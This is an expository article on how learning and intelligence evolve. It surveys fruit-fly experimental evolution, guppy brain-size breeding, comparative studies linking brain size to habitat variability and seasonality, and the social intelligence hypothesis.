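All these models reward animals for their behavior, whatever mechanism produces it. Seth makes this criticism of Godfrey-Smith, who uses "cognition" for both behavior and the mechanisms behind it. Seth borrows an example from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. An ant crossing a beach traces a very complicated path because the beach is complicated, but the ant may be following one simple rule: if there is a clump of sand on the left, turn right, and vice versa.

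Seth connects the environmental complexity thesis with the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in 1956. Under this law, a system needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces if it is to keep an outcome steady. A thermostat that can only switch a furnace on and off can keep a house warm in winter but can't cool it in a heat wave. The law concerns the number of responses, not how the system chooses among them, so an animal could satisfy it with a long list of reflexes.

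The thesis applies to very simple organisms for the same reason. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) uses it to propose a way to identify which bacteria are likely to behave in complex ways, based on their genomes and signaling systems. If environmental complexity can explain bacterial behavior, something else has to explain why some animals simulate their actions before taking them.

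Some simulations do show how an agent's internal control evolves. In Seth's work, simulated robots had to find their way home with either reliable or noisy sensors. Those with reliable sensors evolved to rely on one sense, while those with noisy sensors evolved to combine several. Seth also added random errors to a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Whether the players evolved longer memories depended on where in the game the errors occurred. In both cases uncertainty changed how the agents controlled their behavior, but more inputs and a longer memory are not the additional level of control that Tomasello attributes to mammals.

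It isn't settled whether such levels form a sequence. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) considers whether some especially important cognitive inventions might fall into a natural order, even though evolution branches and is often gradual.

A model of a transition from one way of controlling behavior to another would have to compare the two under the same conditions. Suppose a squirrel scores 1 for picking the better route to a nut and 0 otherwise, minus the upkeep of its nervous system. A squirrel that follows a simple rule is right 80 percent of the time and has an upkeep of 0.05, while one that imagines both routes first is right 90 percent of the time and has an upkeep of 0.20. The simple squirrel averages 0.75 and the planner 0.70, so planning does not spread. If the branches become less predictable, so that the simple squirrel is right only 60 percent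 of the time and the planner 85 percent, the simple squirrel averages 0.55 and the planner 0.65. Planning now does better because the simple squirrel's accuracy fell by 20 points and the planner's by only 5. If the branches moved so erratically that imagining them was no help, the planner would be right no more often than the simple squirrel and would still have the higher upkeep. Models of cue use and learning do not make this comparison, though a few models of planning do.

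## Evolving learning in the laboratory

Fruit flies produce a new generation every two weeks, so biologists can set a population's living conditions and watch it evolve for a year or two. This method is called experimental evolution. In ordinary selective breeding, a breeder who wants good learners tests the flies and mates the top scorers, regardless of their other traits. In experimental evolution, the biologist only creates a situation in which learning is useful. A fly that learns well but lays few eggs leaves few descendants, so learning improves only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

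Mery's *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) describes an experiment of this kind, which began with 2,000 flies caught in Basel. In each generation, 150 flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one dish also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The flies then got fresh dishes without quinine. Mery bred the next generation only from eggs laid during the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. A female therefore left more offspring if she learned which fruit had been bitter and still avoided it hours later.

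The bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones. An inherited taste for orange would have helped a fly in an odd-numbered generation but handicapped her daughters. Anyone who knew the schedule could have predicted which fruit would be bitter, but a fly can't tell whether her generation is odd or even. How unpredictable an environment is therefore depends partly on what information the animal can get.

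Eight populations lived under this regime, and eight control populations never encountered quinine. From about generation 15, flies in the first group laid noticeably more of their eggs on the correct fruit. Tests in later generations showed that they learned faster and remembered longer. They changed their preference after a single 45-minute session with a bitter fruit, while control flies needed 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. After a longer training, they still avoided the fruit three hours later, while control flies no longer avoided it after two hours. Mery estimates that by generation 23 the improvement gave them a 15 percent advantage in long-run reproductive success under these conditions.

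This comparison provides limited evidence about unpredictability because Mery also bred the control flies from eggs laid on orange in odd generations and on pineapple in even ones. Both groups faced the same alternation, but only one had a cue to the right fruit. The difference between them is good evidence that learning requires a usable cue, but testing whether change matters would require varying the change as well.

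### Varying change and reliability separately

In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) complained that there were "few hard facts" about how learning evolves. They tested Stephens's argument about timescales, described earlier, by treating change as two separate quantities. The first, which they call fixity, is how consistently the same choice remains best from one generation to the next. The second is how reliably a fly's own experience points to the best choice.

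The calculation for the larva in its pond applies here. If orange is the better fruit in a fraction f of generations, and a fly's experience identifies the better fruit with probability r, then learning that carries no fitness penalty is worthwhile only when r is greater than f. With f at 0.6 and r at 0.9, flies should evolve to learn. If the values are swapped, they should evolve a fixed preference for orange.

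Dunlap and Stephens let fly populations evolve for 30 generations under different combinations of fixity and reliability. Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), which includes the experiment, reports that the combination determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, as the theory predicts. Lower fixity and lower reliability both make the environment less predictable, but lower fixity favors learning while lower reliability works against it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that uncertainty favors flexibility, but only for uncertainty that comes from lower fixity.

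A second experiment tested which cues flies would evolve to learn about. As *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016) explains, the flies chose between two egg-laying sites that differed in odor and color. In some populations color was the better guide to which site would contain quinine, and in others odor was. After 40 generations, flies from populations where odor had been reliable learned better about odor than about color, and the reverse was true where color had been reliable. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that this matched the model's predictions.

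Psychologists call such a bias prepared learning. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) discusses the flies alongside a case in rats, which easily associate a taste with sickness and a sight or sound with an electric shock, but not the other way round. Dunlap and Stephens set the flies' history themselves, whereas biologists can only guess at the history that gave rats their bias.

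### Learning in a constant environment

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested the prediction that learning is useless when the same fruit is best in every generation (f = 1). They always bred some fly populations from eggs laid on orange and others from eggs laid on pineapple. Half the populations in each group first encountered the wrong fruit laced with quinine, so they could learn to avoid it, while the other half had to rely on inherited preference. Contrary to the prediction, the populations exposed to quinine evolved better learning.

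The rule that r must exceed f assumes that inherited preferences have caught up with the environment, and these flies' preferences had not. Selection for orange without quinine raised the share of eggs laid on orange from 58 percent in the original flies to only 72 percent after 23 generations. When selection without quinine favored pineapple, the share laid on pineapple rose from 42 to only 47 percent. Many eggs still ended up on the wrong fruit, so a fly that could learn could do much better.

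Learning can therefore improve in a constant environment, though change may help. Flies from the populations in which the bitter fruit alternated learned to avoid either fruit. The results under constant conditions were less consistent. Flies selected for orange showed no clear learning at generation 23 and only a modest amount at generation 46, by which time an insecticide accident had destroyed about a third of the populations. Flies selected for pineapple learned clearly, but mainly when the experimenters made pineapple bitter. Mery could not explain this pattern, given that orange had been the bitter fruit throughout their evolution.

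The opportunity to learn also slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange, which the flies already slightly favored, but sped up the evolution of one for pineapple. One possible reason is that experience changes behavior most in flies without a strong preference. If a population tends to prefer the wrong fruit, its less biased members learn more, which increases their advantage and strengthens selection against the bias. If the population already tends to prefer the right fruit, learning helps the flies with weaker preferences choose it too, which weakens selection for a stronger inborn preference.

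### The costs of better learning

Flies from Basel evolved markedly better learning within about two dozen generations, so they already had the necessary genetic variation. Something must have kept better learning from evolving in the wild. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, suggests that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and reviews several measurements of those drawbacks in the populations that had evolved under the alternating regime.

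The most important disadvantage of the learning populations was that their larvae competed less well for scarce food. The experimenters put eggs from each population into vials with an equal number of eggs from a white-eyed strain and so little food that most larvae died. Control flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors in their vials, but flies from the learning populations made up only about 55 percent of theirs. When food was plentiful, Mery found no significant difference. The larvae had this disadvantage under scarcity whether or not they would ever learn anything as adults.

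Better learners also aged faster. Females lived 15 percent shorter lives than control females, and males 10 percent shorter lives than control males. Conversely, populations that evolved slower aging learned worse than their controls. So did populations that evolved to survive on very poor food. Kawecki considers the shorter lifespan less important in nature, where few flies live long enough to grow old.

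The act of learning may also reduce egg-laying. Mery trained flies every day for 24 days, switching which fruit was made bitter with quinine each day. Flies from the learning populations gradually laid fewer eggs than flies from the same populations that were not exposed to quinine, while the training had no such effect on control flies. Toward the end, the learning populations that still learned best were those whose egg-laying had declined most. This correlation is based on only five populations, and just two of them showed a strong decline. The flies also had little food, which may have made the effect larger than usual. If the effect is real, learning in an environment that changes too often within a lifetime reduces reproduction as well as being less informative.

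### Learning about mates

Fruit juice and quinine are very different from the rivals and companions that Tomasello regards as the main source of uncertainty. A few experiments come somewhat closer by changing the flies' social lives. Male flies waste effort courting females that will not mate, and they learn from experience to recognize such females. Kawecki describes an experiment by Reif and colleagues in which males and females lived together for two weeks in each generation in some populations but for only 18 hours in others. After 21 generations, males from the two-week populations were better at this kind of learning.

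In nature, male fruit flies gather on rotting fruit, fight off rivals and search for females. Hollis and Kawecki forced populations of the flies into monogamy, and after a few dozen generations the males had become worse at learning, as Zimmer (2014) reported in the New York Times. This fits the idea that competition for mates helps to maintain learning. But monogamy removed the rivals altogether, along with the need to search and choose, so the result can't show whether the rivals' unpredictability mattered. Learning might also help males deal with rivals that behaved in exactly the same way every day.

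### Whether the flies gained a new form of control

The first set of learning populations improved at more than the task used to select them. The flies also learned better with apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. Kawecki reports that they also did better in a different kind of test, in which an odor was paired with violent shaking and the flies later chose between that odor and another. A day later, they still remembered the association better than control flies did, although selection had only required them to remember for about six hours. Flies can do nothing to affect what happens during the shaking, whereas in the egg-laying task they learn by landing on the fruit and tasting it. Both kinds of learning improved, although psychologists often attribute them to different mechanisms.

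Even so, all these tasks involve avoiding a smell or taste that has been paired with something unpleasant. None requires a fly to compare imagined actions or check its own judgment. After 315 minutes of training, the control flies avoided the bitter fruit just as strongly as the evolved learners did. Selection had apparently made an existing process faster and its results longer-lasting, which is not the kind of transition Tomasello's theory requires.

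Small improvements in learning, like those in the flies, may still be how more advanced abilities begin. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* proposes that selection can produce a wide range of abilities by adjusting how quickly animals strengthen and lose associations, and how they group pieces of information into larger units. If so, many such improvements could add up to something that looks like a new level of control. About 50 generations are far too few to test this, so the absence of planning in the flies is not evidence against Tomasello.

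Longer experiments are scarce. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes the literature that directly tests how learning evolves as "still small", even counting work on digital organisms. According to Cognition on the Wing's page *experimental evolution of cognition*, Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved flies when it closed during the pandemic and is now planning new experiments.

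### Guppies bred for larger brains

Other biologists have bred animals for brain size. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the brains of the large-brained fish were about 9 percent larger than those of the small-brained fish. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart to get food. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced about 19 percent fewer offspring in their first brood.

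Zegni Triki and colleagues (2023) later tested executive control directly, using male guppies from lines bred for a larger or smaller telencephalon, the front part of the brain. Those with a larger one did better on tests of inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility, but no better on a simple association task. Enlarging one brain region can thus improve executive control without improving basic learning, which is more relevant to Tomasello's theory than faster learning in flies.

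The guppy experiments don't show what would favor such a change in nature, however, because the researchers chose the parents by their brains, and unpredictable surroundings played no part. In the fly experiments, selection came from the surroundings, but the flies evolved only better associative learning. To test whether unpredictability could produce the change seen in the guppies, researchers would have to keep guppies for many generations in tanks that differed in how predictable food or predators were, without choosing the parents, and then measure the descendants' brains and executive control.

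## Brain size and variable habitats

An experiment of that kind would take many years, but biologists can get a rougher answer sooner by comparing wild species. If variable habitats favor larger brains, species that live in them should tend to have larger brains for their body size than species in stable ones.

Most of these comparisons test the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved as protection against environmental change. John Allman and colleagues proposed an early version in a 1993 paper on brain weight and lifespan in primates. They argued that the brain stores information about resources, so an animal can "survive occasional catastrophes by switching to alternative resources" (quoted in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*). They expected long-lived species to have larger brains, because an animal that lives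 for 40 years is more likely to face a catastrophe than one that lives for 4. The ecologist Daniel Sol later broadened the hypothesis to cover any new ecological or social challenge that an animal can meet by learning or inventing something.

Suppose ice covers the bark where small birds usually find insects. Under the hypothesis, birds with larger brains are more likely to find another way to feed, such as prying seeds out of cones, so more of them live until spring. They would pass their larger brains on to their chicks, and the average brain size in the population would grow over the generations. The hypothesis fails if large-brained birds are no more inventive than others, if inventive birds survive no better, or if their better survival does not make up for the extra food a larger brain needs.

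There is fairly good evidence that birds with relatively large brains cope better with change. *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, 2017) cites studies in which these birds innovated more, died at lower rates and coped better in places that people had altered. It is harder to test whether variable habitats caused larger brains to evolve, because any such increase would have happened long ago.

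### How biologists compare species

Big animals have big brains mainly because they are big, so these studies use relative brain size, which is brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size. In birds, brain mass rises roughly with body mass to the power of 0.59. A species twice as heavy as another should therefore have a brain about 1.5 times as heavy. Its relative brain size is large if its brain is heavier than that and small if it is lighter. (Whether a relatively large brain means better executive control is a separate question.)

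Related species also pose a statistical problem. Suppose a biologist finds that ten species of crow have large brains and live in variable habitats, while ten species of pigeon have small brains and live in stable ones. These may not be twenty independent pieces of evidence, because all the crows may have inherited their large brains from one ancestor and all the pigeons their small brains from another. Brain size may have changed only once, and any other difference between those two ancestors, such as their diet, could explain the change.

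A phylogenetic comparison deals with this by using the species' family tree. It usually relies on a form of regression that assumes species resemble each other more the more history they share. Ten similar crow species then count for much less than ten similar species from distant branches. Strong support requires brains and habitats to have changed together many times, on separate branches. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* points out that the method can't establish causes, because it finds only correlations, and that it has to infer past environments from present ones.

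### Larger brains in more variable places

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared 1,217 bird species. They estimated brain volume by measuring how much lead shot filled the skulls of 4,744 museum specimens. They used 15 years of satellite data to calculate how much the greenness of vegetation across each species' range changed within a year and between years, since greener land generally offers more food. They also calculated how long snow lay on the ground.

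Sayol and colleagues' main analysis covered 835 species that stay in the same region all year. Relative brain size was larger where greenness varied more within the year, where snow lay longer and where greenness varied more from one year to the next. All three tend to increase toward the poles, so they combined them into two uncorrelated measures. The first captures overall variability and is highest at high latitudes. The second mostly captures differences between years at low latitudes, such as occasional droughts.

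Both measures were associated with larger brains, but the effect was small. Sayol and colleagues estimate that a species one standard deviation above average on the first measure has a brain about 4 percent larger than expected, while the same difference on the second measure goes with a brain about 2 percent larger. Together, the two measures account for only 4 percent of the variation in brain size that remains after removing the effect of body size. The relationship remained when they controlled for diet, incubation time and several aspects of social life.

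The figure was higher in some groups, at 44 percent in owls and 19 percent in woodpeckers and their relatives, though these estimates come from only 21 and 31 species, respectively. In the order that includes grouse and pheasants, brains were, if anything, smaller in more variable habitats. Migratory birds showed no relationship, which makes sense because they leave before winter. The farther they travel, the smaller their brains tend to be, perhaps because long flights leave less energy for the brain.

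Sayol and colleagues then tried to reconstruct how the pattern arose. They used the family tree to estimate when lineages had moved between tropical and temperate regions and when they had started or stopped migrating. They compared models in which brain size changes at random with models in which it evolves toward a different optimum for each way of life. The best model had a higher optimum for birds that live in temperate regions all year than for tropical residents.

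We would expect this if birds evolved larger brains after moving into more seasonal regions. But Sayol and colleagues acknowledge that the birds that moved there may already have had large brains. They argue that this would still fit the cognitive buffer hypothesis, because a large brain uses so much energy that a lineage would probably lose it if it brought no benefit in the new region. This reasonably explains why birds keep large brains, but it doesn't explain why they evolved them.

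### Which came first

Fristoe and colleagues addressed both questions. They first tested whether large brains protect birds from environmental change by comparing how much populations fluctuate in more and less variable places. They used data on 126 species of North American land bird, which volunteers count every breeding season along fixed roadside routes. Small-brained species had less stable populations where temperature or rainfall was more variable, while large-brained species were about equally stable everywhere. The analysis accounted for lifespan, body size, migration and several other traits.

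Next they tested whether large brains or variable habitats came first in 1,288 non-migratory species. They classified each species by relative brain size (large or small) and habitat (variable or stable), then used the family tree to estimate how readily lineages had switched between these categories. If variable habitats cause larger brains to evolve, small-brained lineages should have become large-brained more readily in variable habitats than in stable ones.

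Fristoe and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs for "large" and "variable", and none of them produced this result. With both cutoffs at the median, large brains seemed somewhat more likely to evolve in stable habitats. However, large-brained lineages moved from stable to variable habitats more readily than small-brained lineages did, except with the strictest cutoffs. They were no more likely to move in the other direction, so this difference is not just a sign that large-brained birds spread more easily everywhere. Parrots, hornbills and bowerbirds have some of the largest relative brain sizes among birds, and they apparently evolved large brains without living in especially harsh or variable climates.

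On this account, variable habitats act mainly as a filter. Species that already have large brains are better able to settle there, or to survive when the climate becomes more variable. The correlation that Sayol and colleagues found would be real, but most of the causation would run from brains to habitats.

The evidence is stronger against large jumps in brain size than against small increases. Sorting species into two groups could easily miss an effect as small as the one Sayol and colleagues estimated, because a lineage whose brain grew by 4 percent after it moved north would usually stay in the same group. Both studies also base their estimates of ancestral habitats on where the birds live now.

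Climate may also be the wrong kind of variability to measure. Fristoe and colleagues note that parrots and hornbills live in fairly steady climates but often have to cope with fruit that appears in different places at different times. They also warn against using this to defend the hypothesis. If every difficulty counts as variability, then the needs to solve problems, remember places and cope with droughts are all treated as the same selection pressure, although they may favor quite different abilities.

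### Coping with winter on a small brain

Grouse live all year in some of the coldest and most changeable places on land, yet their brains are among the smallest of any bird's for their body size. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, asked whether such species are exceptions. They divided the world into six regions, ranging from warm, steady climates to cold, variable and unpredictable ones, and looked at the relative brain sizes of 1,280 non-migratory species.

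In most regions, brain sizes followed a bell curve, with medium-sized brains the most common. In the coldest and most variable regions, there were more large and more small brains than expected and almost none in between. Fristoe and Botero drew 10,000 random samples of the same number of species from the worldwide list and found that chance would very rarely produce this pattern. The pattern was absent in migratory birds that breed in the same regions, which suggests that winter is responsible.

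The small-brained residents shared other traits. They could live largely on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are plentiful all winter but hard to digest and require a large gut. Their large bodies held heat and fat better, and their many offspring let their numbers recover after a bad winter. Large-brained birds need richer food and raise fewer young. The guppies bred for larger brains also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, so there may be a real trade-off between brain size and both gut size and number of offspring.

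Needles are always available, so a grouse that can eat them avoids much of the uncertainty about food that a jay or a tit has to deal with by searching and remembering. The large-brained strategy is more common in these regions, but a harsh and unpredictable climate evidently does not always favor it. Natural selection can also favor animals that are less affected by changes in their environment, as in the models of cautious generalists.

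### Food shortages and the energy a brain needs

A starving animal can save energy by moving less or putting off breeding. But it cannot turn down its brain's energy supply, and an interruption generally does lasting harm to the brain's development and performance, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023). This is the basis of the expensive brain hypothesis, which Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik set out in 2009. It holds that a species can evolve a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less for something else, such as digestion or reproduction. Regular periods of unavoidable hunger therefore limit how large the brain can become.

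The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that lean seasons favor larger brains because they help animals find food, while the expensive brain hypothesis predicts smaller brains because they need less energy.

*Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* (Luo, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) gives some support to the second prediction. Luo and colleagues measured the brains of 171 male frogs and toads from 30 species in the Hengduan Mountains of China. Species from places where temperature varied more over the year had smaller brains for their body size. They suggest that insects are scarce for longer in these places and that a smaller brain helps a frog survive a longer hibernation. A frog's brain tissue uses about as much energy per gram as a mammal's, but its whole body uses less than a tenth as much, so its brain uses a larger share of its energy than a mammal's does.

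The frog result is not very strong. When Luo and colleagues tested temperature alone, its relationship with brain size was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). A longer dry season went with slightly larger brains, and the test statistic was about as large as the one for temperature. When temperature, rainfall and the dry season were in the same model, the evidence for temperature became stronger and the evidence for the dry season largely disappeared. Variation in rainfall and differences in temperature between years had no detectable effect in any test.

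Both hypotheses can be true at once. If lean seasons favor larger brains in some ways and limit them in others, the two effects can cancel out, and a simple comparison of brain size and habitat may show no relationship. *Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* found no relationship between relative brain size and habitat seasonality among living primates. This could mean that seasons have no effect on primate brain size, or that they have two opposite effects.

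Janneke van Woerden and colleagues found a way to tell these apart in studies of primates, which Graber (2017) summarizes and extends in *Social and Ecological Aspects of Brain Size Evolution*. They measured variation in the habitat separately from variation in the diet. For the habitat, they calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of monthly plant growth. For the diet, they calculated the same coefficient for the most nutritious type of food that made up at least a tenth of what the species ate. The habitat coefficient minus the diet coefficient indicates how well the species buffers itself against the seasons. For example, if the coefficient is 0.5 for plant growth and 0.2 for the diet, the buffer is 0.3.

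Primates whose diets fluctuated more had smaller brains, as the expensive brain hypothesis predicts. This was true both of monkeys and apes and of lemurs and their relatives. Among monkeys and apes, species with larger brains also kept their diets steadier than their habitats, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. Graber, van Schaik and Isler (2016), in *Seasonality and Brain Size*, report this buffering in both the American monkeys and the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia, but not in lemurs and their relatives, which have other ways to survive lean seasons, such as storing fat or becoming torpid.

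The link between steady diets and large brains could exist because a reliable food supply allows larger brains to evolve, or because larger brains help animals find good food all year. Van Woerden's measure of buffering shows that some species stay well fed in seasonal places, but neither it nor the studies of birds show which came first.

Graber applied the same method to 41 other mammals, nearly all of them carnivores and rodents. Again, species with more variable diets had smaller brains. But the evidence that larger-brained species were better at buffering the seasons was weak (p = 0.09), and only slightly stronger in a combined sample of 115 mammals that included the primates (p = 0.06). Among the 41 species, those in the most seasonal habitats were more likely to hibernate and ate more meat, which is less seasonal than fruit or insects. Graber also cites a study by Weisbecker and colleagues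 in which marsupials from more seasonal habitats had smaller brains.

The evidence from mammals therefore gives the cognitive buffer hypothesis less support than the evidence from birds. Graber suggests that this is because birds can fly. A bird can check distant places for food with little effort and move from one peak of abundance to the next, so knowing where and when to look is more useful to it than to a badger. Studies of tropical bats could test this idea, since bats are mammals that can fly. Measurement problems may also contribute to the difference. Satellite data on plant growth are a poor guide to how much prey a carnivore can find, and snow can make the land look barren even where animals still have plenty to eat.

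### Lifespan and recent comparisons

If large brains protect animals from danger, large-brained species should live longer. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, by Sol, Székely and colleagues, found lower adult mortality in bird species with relatively large brains. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (2017) found that these species also live longer. *A synergistic approach explains the evolutionary connection between brain size and longevity* (Silva, 2020) describes an analysis by Jiménez-Ortega and colleagues that supports a direct effect of brain size on lifespan.

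This is only indirect support, because longer lives don't show what the brain protected the animal from. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (2022) concludes that large brains may have protected parrots from environmental variability, predators or both. Causation could also run the other way. In Allman's original argument, a long life was the reason to have a large brain, and a brain that takes years to grow is of little use to an animal that dies young.

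More recent comparative work does not change this picture much. *Slowly but Surely* (2025) reports that larger brains improve the survival of young primates, which would help make up for their slow development. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024) finds that relative brain size has evolved at very uneven rates across mammals, and especially fast in some primates, rodents and carnivores. On the branch leading to humans, the rate was about 23 times the mammalian background rate. Any explanation has to account for such bursts, but the rates alone do not link them to variable habitats.

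*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) extends the search for causes of brain size to octopuses, squid and their relatives. But ecological factors can include a rich diet or food that is hard to extract, neither of which has to be unpredictable. In primates, diet and group size are among the main alternatives to variability as explanations of brain size.

### Why seasonality is a poor measure of unpredictability

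Nearly all these studies measure how much conditions change, usually over the seasons. But seasonal change is often predictable, as it is for the squirrel that responds to shortening days. Imagine three places where half of all months are good, with 10 units of food, and half are poor, with 2. Each place has an average of 6 units and a standard deviation of 4, so its coefficient of variation over all months is 0.67, however the good months are arranged.

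| Place | When the months are good | Coefficient of variation | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular seasons | Every summer month, no winter month | 0.67 | 1 |
| Less regular seasons | 90% of summer months, 10% of winter months | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| No seasons | Half of all months, at random | 0.67 | 0 |

The last column gives Colwell's *P*, an index from 0 (completely unpredictable) to 1 (completely predictable). With two equally common conditions, *P* is 1 − *H*, where *H* is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains once we know the time of year. For the second place, *H* is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47. An animal in the first place could rely on inherited seasonal timing, while one in the third would have to check current conditions. The coefficient of variation is the same for both places. If a researcher first averages each calendar month over many years, the irregular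 changes largely cancel out, and the coefficient then mainly measures variation that an animal could foresee.

Common shrews prepare for winter by shrinking their brains, which fits the expensive brain hypothesis. *Profound seasonal changes in brain size and architecture in the common shrew* (2018) notes that the food supply changes predictably with the seasons. In *Captivity alters behaviour but not seasonal brain size change* (2025), average brain volume was about 7.5 percent smaller in wild winter shrews than in summer juveniles, and about 6 percent smaller in captive winter shrews.

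Predictable seasons may still favor intelligence. A bird that stores thousands of seeds each autumn needs a good memory to find them, even if winter always arrives in the same week. A real relationship between seasonality and brain size could therefore have nothing to do with unpredictability.

Fristoe and colleagues included Colwell's *P* for temperature, rainfall and plant growth in their data, but merged it with averages and seasonal variation because the three are closely correlated. Cold places with strong seasons also tend to have the least predictable temperatures. Seasonality is therefore of some use as a rough guide to unpredictability on a global scale, but the merged measure can't show whether seasonality or unpredictability affected the birds.

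The best evidence on unpredictability itself is the variation between years that Sayol and colleagues measured, because animals can't use the time of year to predict a drought that comes only in some years. Taken alone, variation between years explained 4 percent of the differences in relative brain size among resident birds, while variation within the year explained only 2 percent. Their second measure, which was almost unrelated to the seasons, was also associated with larger brains. These results modestly support a role for unpredictability, but it is again unclear whether larger brains or life in variable habitats came first, and the frogs showed no such relationship.

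None of these measures captures uncertainty about what rivals will do, which Tomasello considers the most important kind. Satellites can record how green a forest is and how long the snow lies, but a monkey in a forest that is green all year may still find its rivals hard to predict.

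## Brain size and group living

Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with physical problems such as finding food and making tools. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, recalls the few who disagreed. Michael Chance and Allan Mead suggested in 1953 that the social maneuvering of male baboons might select for intelligence. In 1966 Alison Jolly noticed that some lemur species had intense social lives but seemed inept with objects. She suggested that complex societies had come first and had made primates more intelligent, reversing the usual view that intelligence had made those societies possible.

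The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey took up the idea ten years later in *The social function of intellect* (1976). He began with the puzzle that apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory but do not seem to need this ability in the wild. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees catch termites with probes, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying one another. Humphrey thought that a good tradition of this kind could even replace individual intelligence.

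Humphrey found a possible answer in the laboratory monkeys at Madingley, near Cambridge. Their cages were nearly bare, but each held eight or nine animals, and one day he noticed how much they had to deal with in each other. An infant was pestering its mother, two adolescents were play-fighting, and a female was trying to approach a male who was grooming another. He concluded that primates need their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another.

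Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted these early papers alongside newer studies in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which made the idea popular. Despite its name, the idea covers friendship and reconciliation as well as deceit, as long as the behavior ultimately benefits the individual or its kin.

### How companions differ from the weather

Humphrey compared social life to chess because a rival, unlike a nut, may respond to an animal's first move. If two animals take turns and each has three options per turn, there are 9 possible sequences after two moves and 81 after four, and the first animal's own choices help determine which one occurs. Past experience is of limited use because the animal keeps changing the situation it is trying to predict.

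Companions can also mislead. Byrne describes a young monkey who sees an adult monopolizing good food and screams as though in trouble. His mother, who outranks the adult, rushes over and drives the adult away, leaving him the food. In *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out that when interests conflict, an animal may gain by making others more uncertain.

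Finally, an animal's rivals evolve to become more skillful, whereas winters do not get colder because birds have become better at surviving them. Suppose a mutation lets an animal win 60 percent of its disputes with ordinary group mates. The mutation spreads, and once every animal has it, each again wins half its disputes. An animal without it would now win only 40 percent, so losing it would be a disadvantage, and any further improvement would bring a new advantage. Humphrey called this process a "ratchet" and expected it to stop when social disputes took up too much of the time that animals need for other things.

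The ratchet depends on Humphrey's assumption that clever animals do better socially. If size or strength settled most disputes, the same process would produce bigger or stronger animals instead.

### Competition, cooperation and pair bonds

In the Machiavellian version of the social intelligence hypothesis, the main difficulty of group living is mostly competition with group mates. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that hoofed mammals crowd together on rich pastures, where they could easily exploit one another, yet have not evolved large brains. Dunbar and Shultz also think that competition tends to break groups up, so something else must keep primates together.

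Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello proposed that competition explains the intelligence of other primates, but that humans needed another kind of intelligence to cooperate. They named their proposal after Lev Vygotsky, a psychologist who stressed the role of collaboration and teaching in thought. It matches the last two stages of Tomasello's history of agency. Dunbar and Shultz reply that monkeys and apes already cooperate, since they live in groups to defend themselves jointly against predators. They also object that the proposal covers only one species, though they accept that it may describe how humans came to manage much larger societies.

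Another version concerns pair bonds, mainly in birds. Partners that stay together for years have to coordinate and keep track of each other's behavior. But Hahn and colleagues note that if both partners depend on the same offspring, each may do best by being as predictable as possible. They describe a field experiment in which automated feeders gave wild jackdaws food for visiting with particular birds. The jackdaws quickly dropped companions that brought them no benefit, but kept feeding with their mates whether or not they benefited.

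Dunbar's own version is the social brain hypothesis. Dunbar and Shultz argue that primates gather in groups for safety from predators, which only works if the group stays together. Its members need different amounts of food and rest, so when some want to move on and others do not, some have to give way. Herds of hoofed mammals often drift apart because of these differences. On this account, a monkey needs a large brain partly to restrain its impulses.

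This demands executive control, but it is not clearly a case of unpredictability. A monkey may know exactly when its group is about to leave a fruit tree and still find it hard to stop eating.

### Dunbar's correlation and the number 150

Dunbar supported his hypothesis with a correlation between group size and the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, which is especially large in primates. He measured relative size with the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. In his 1992 analysis of 38 primate genera, those with higher ratios lived in larger groups, but the ratio showed no relationship with the share of fruit in their diet.

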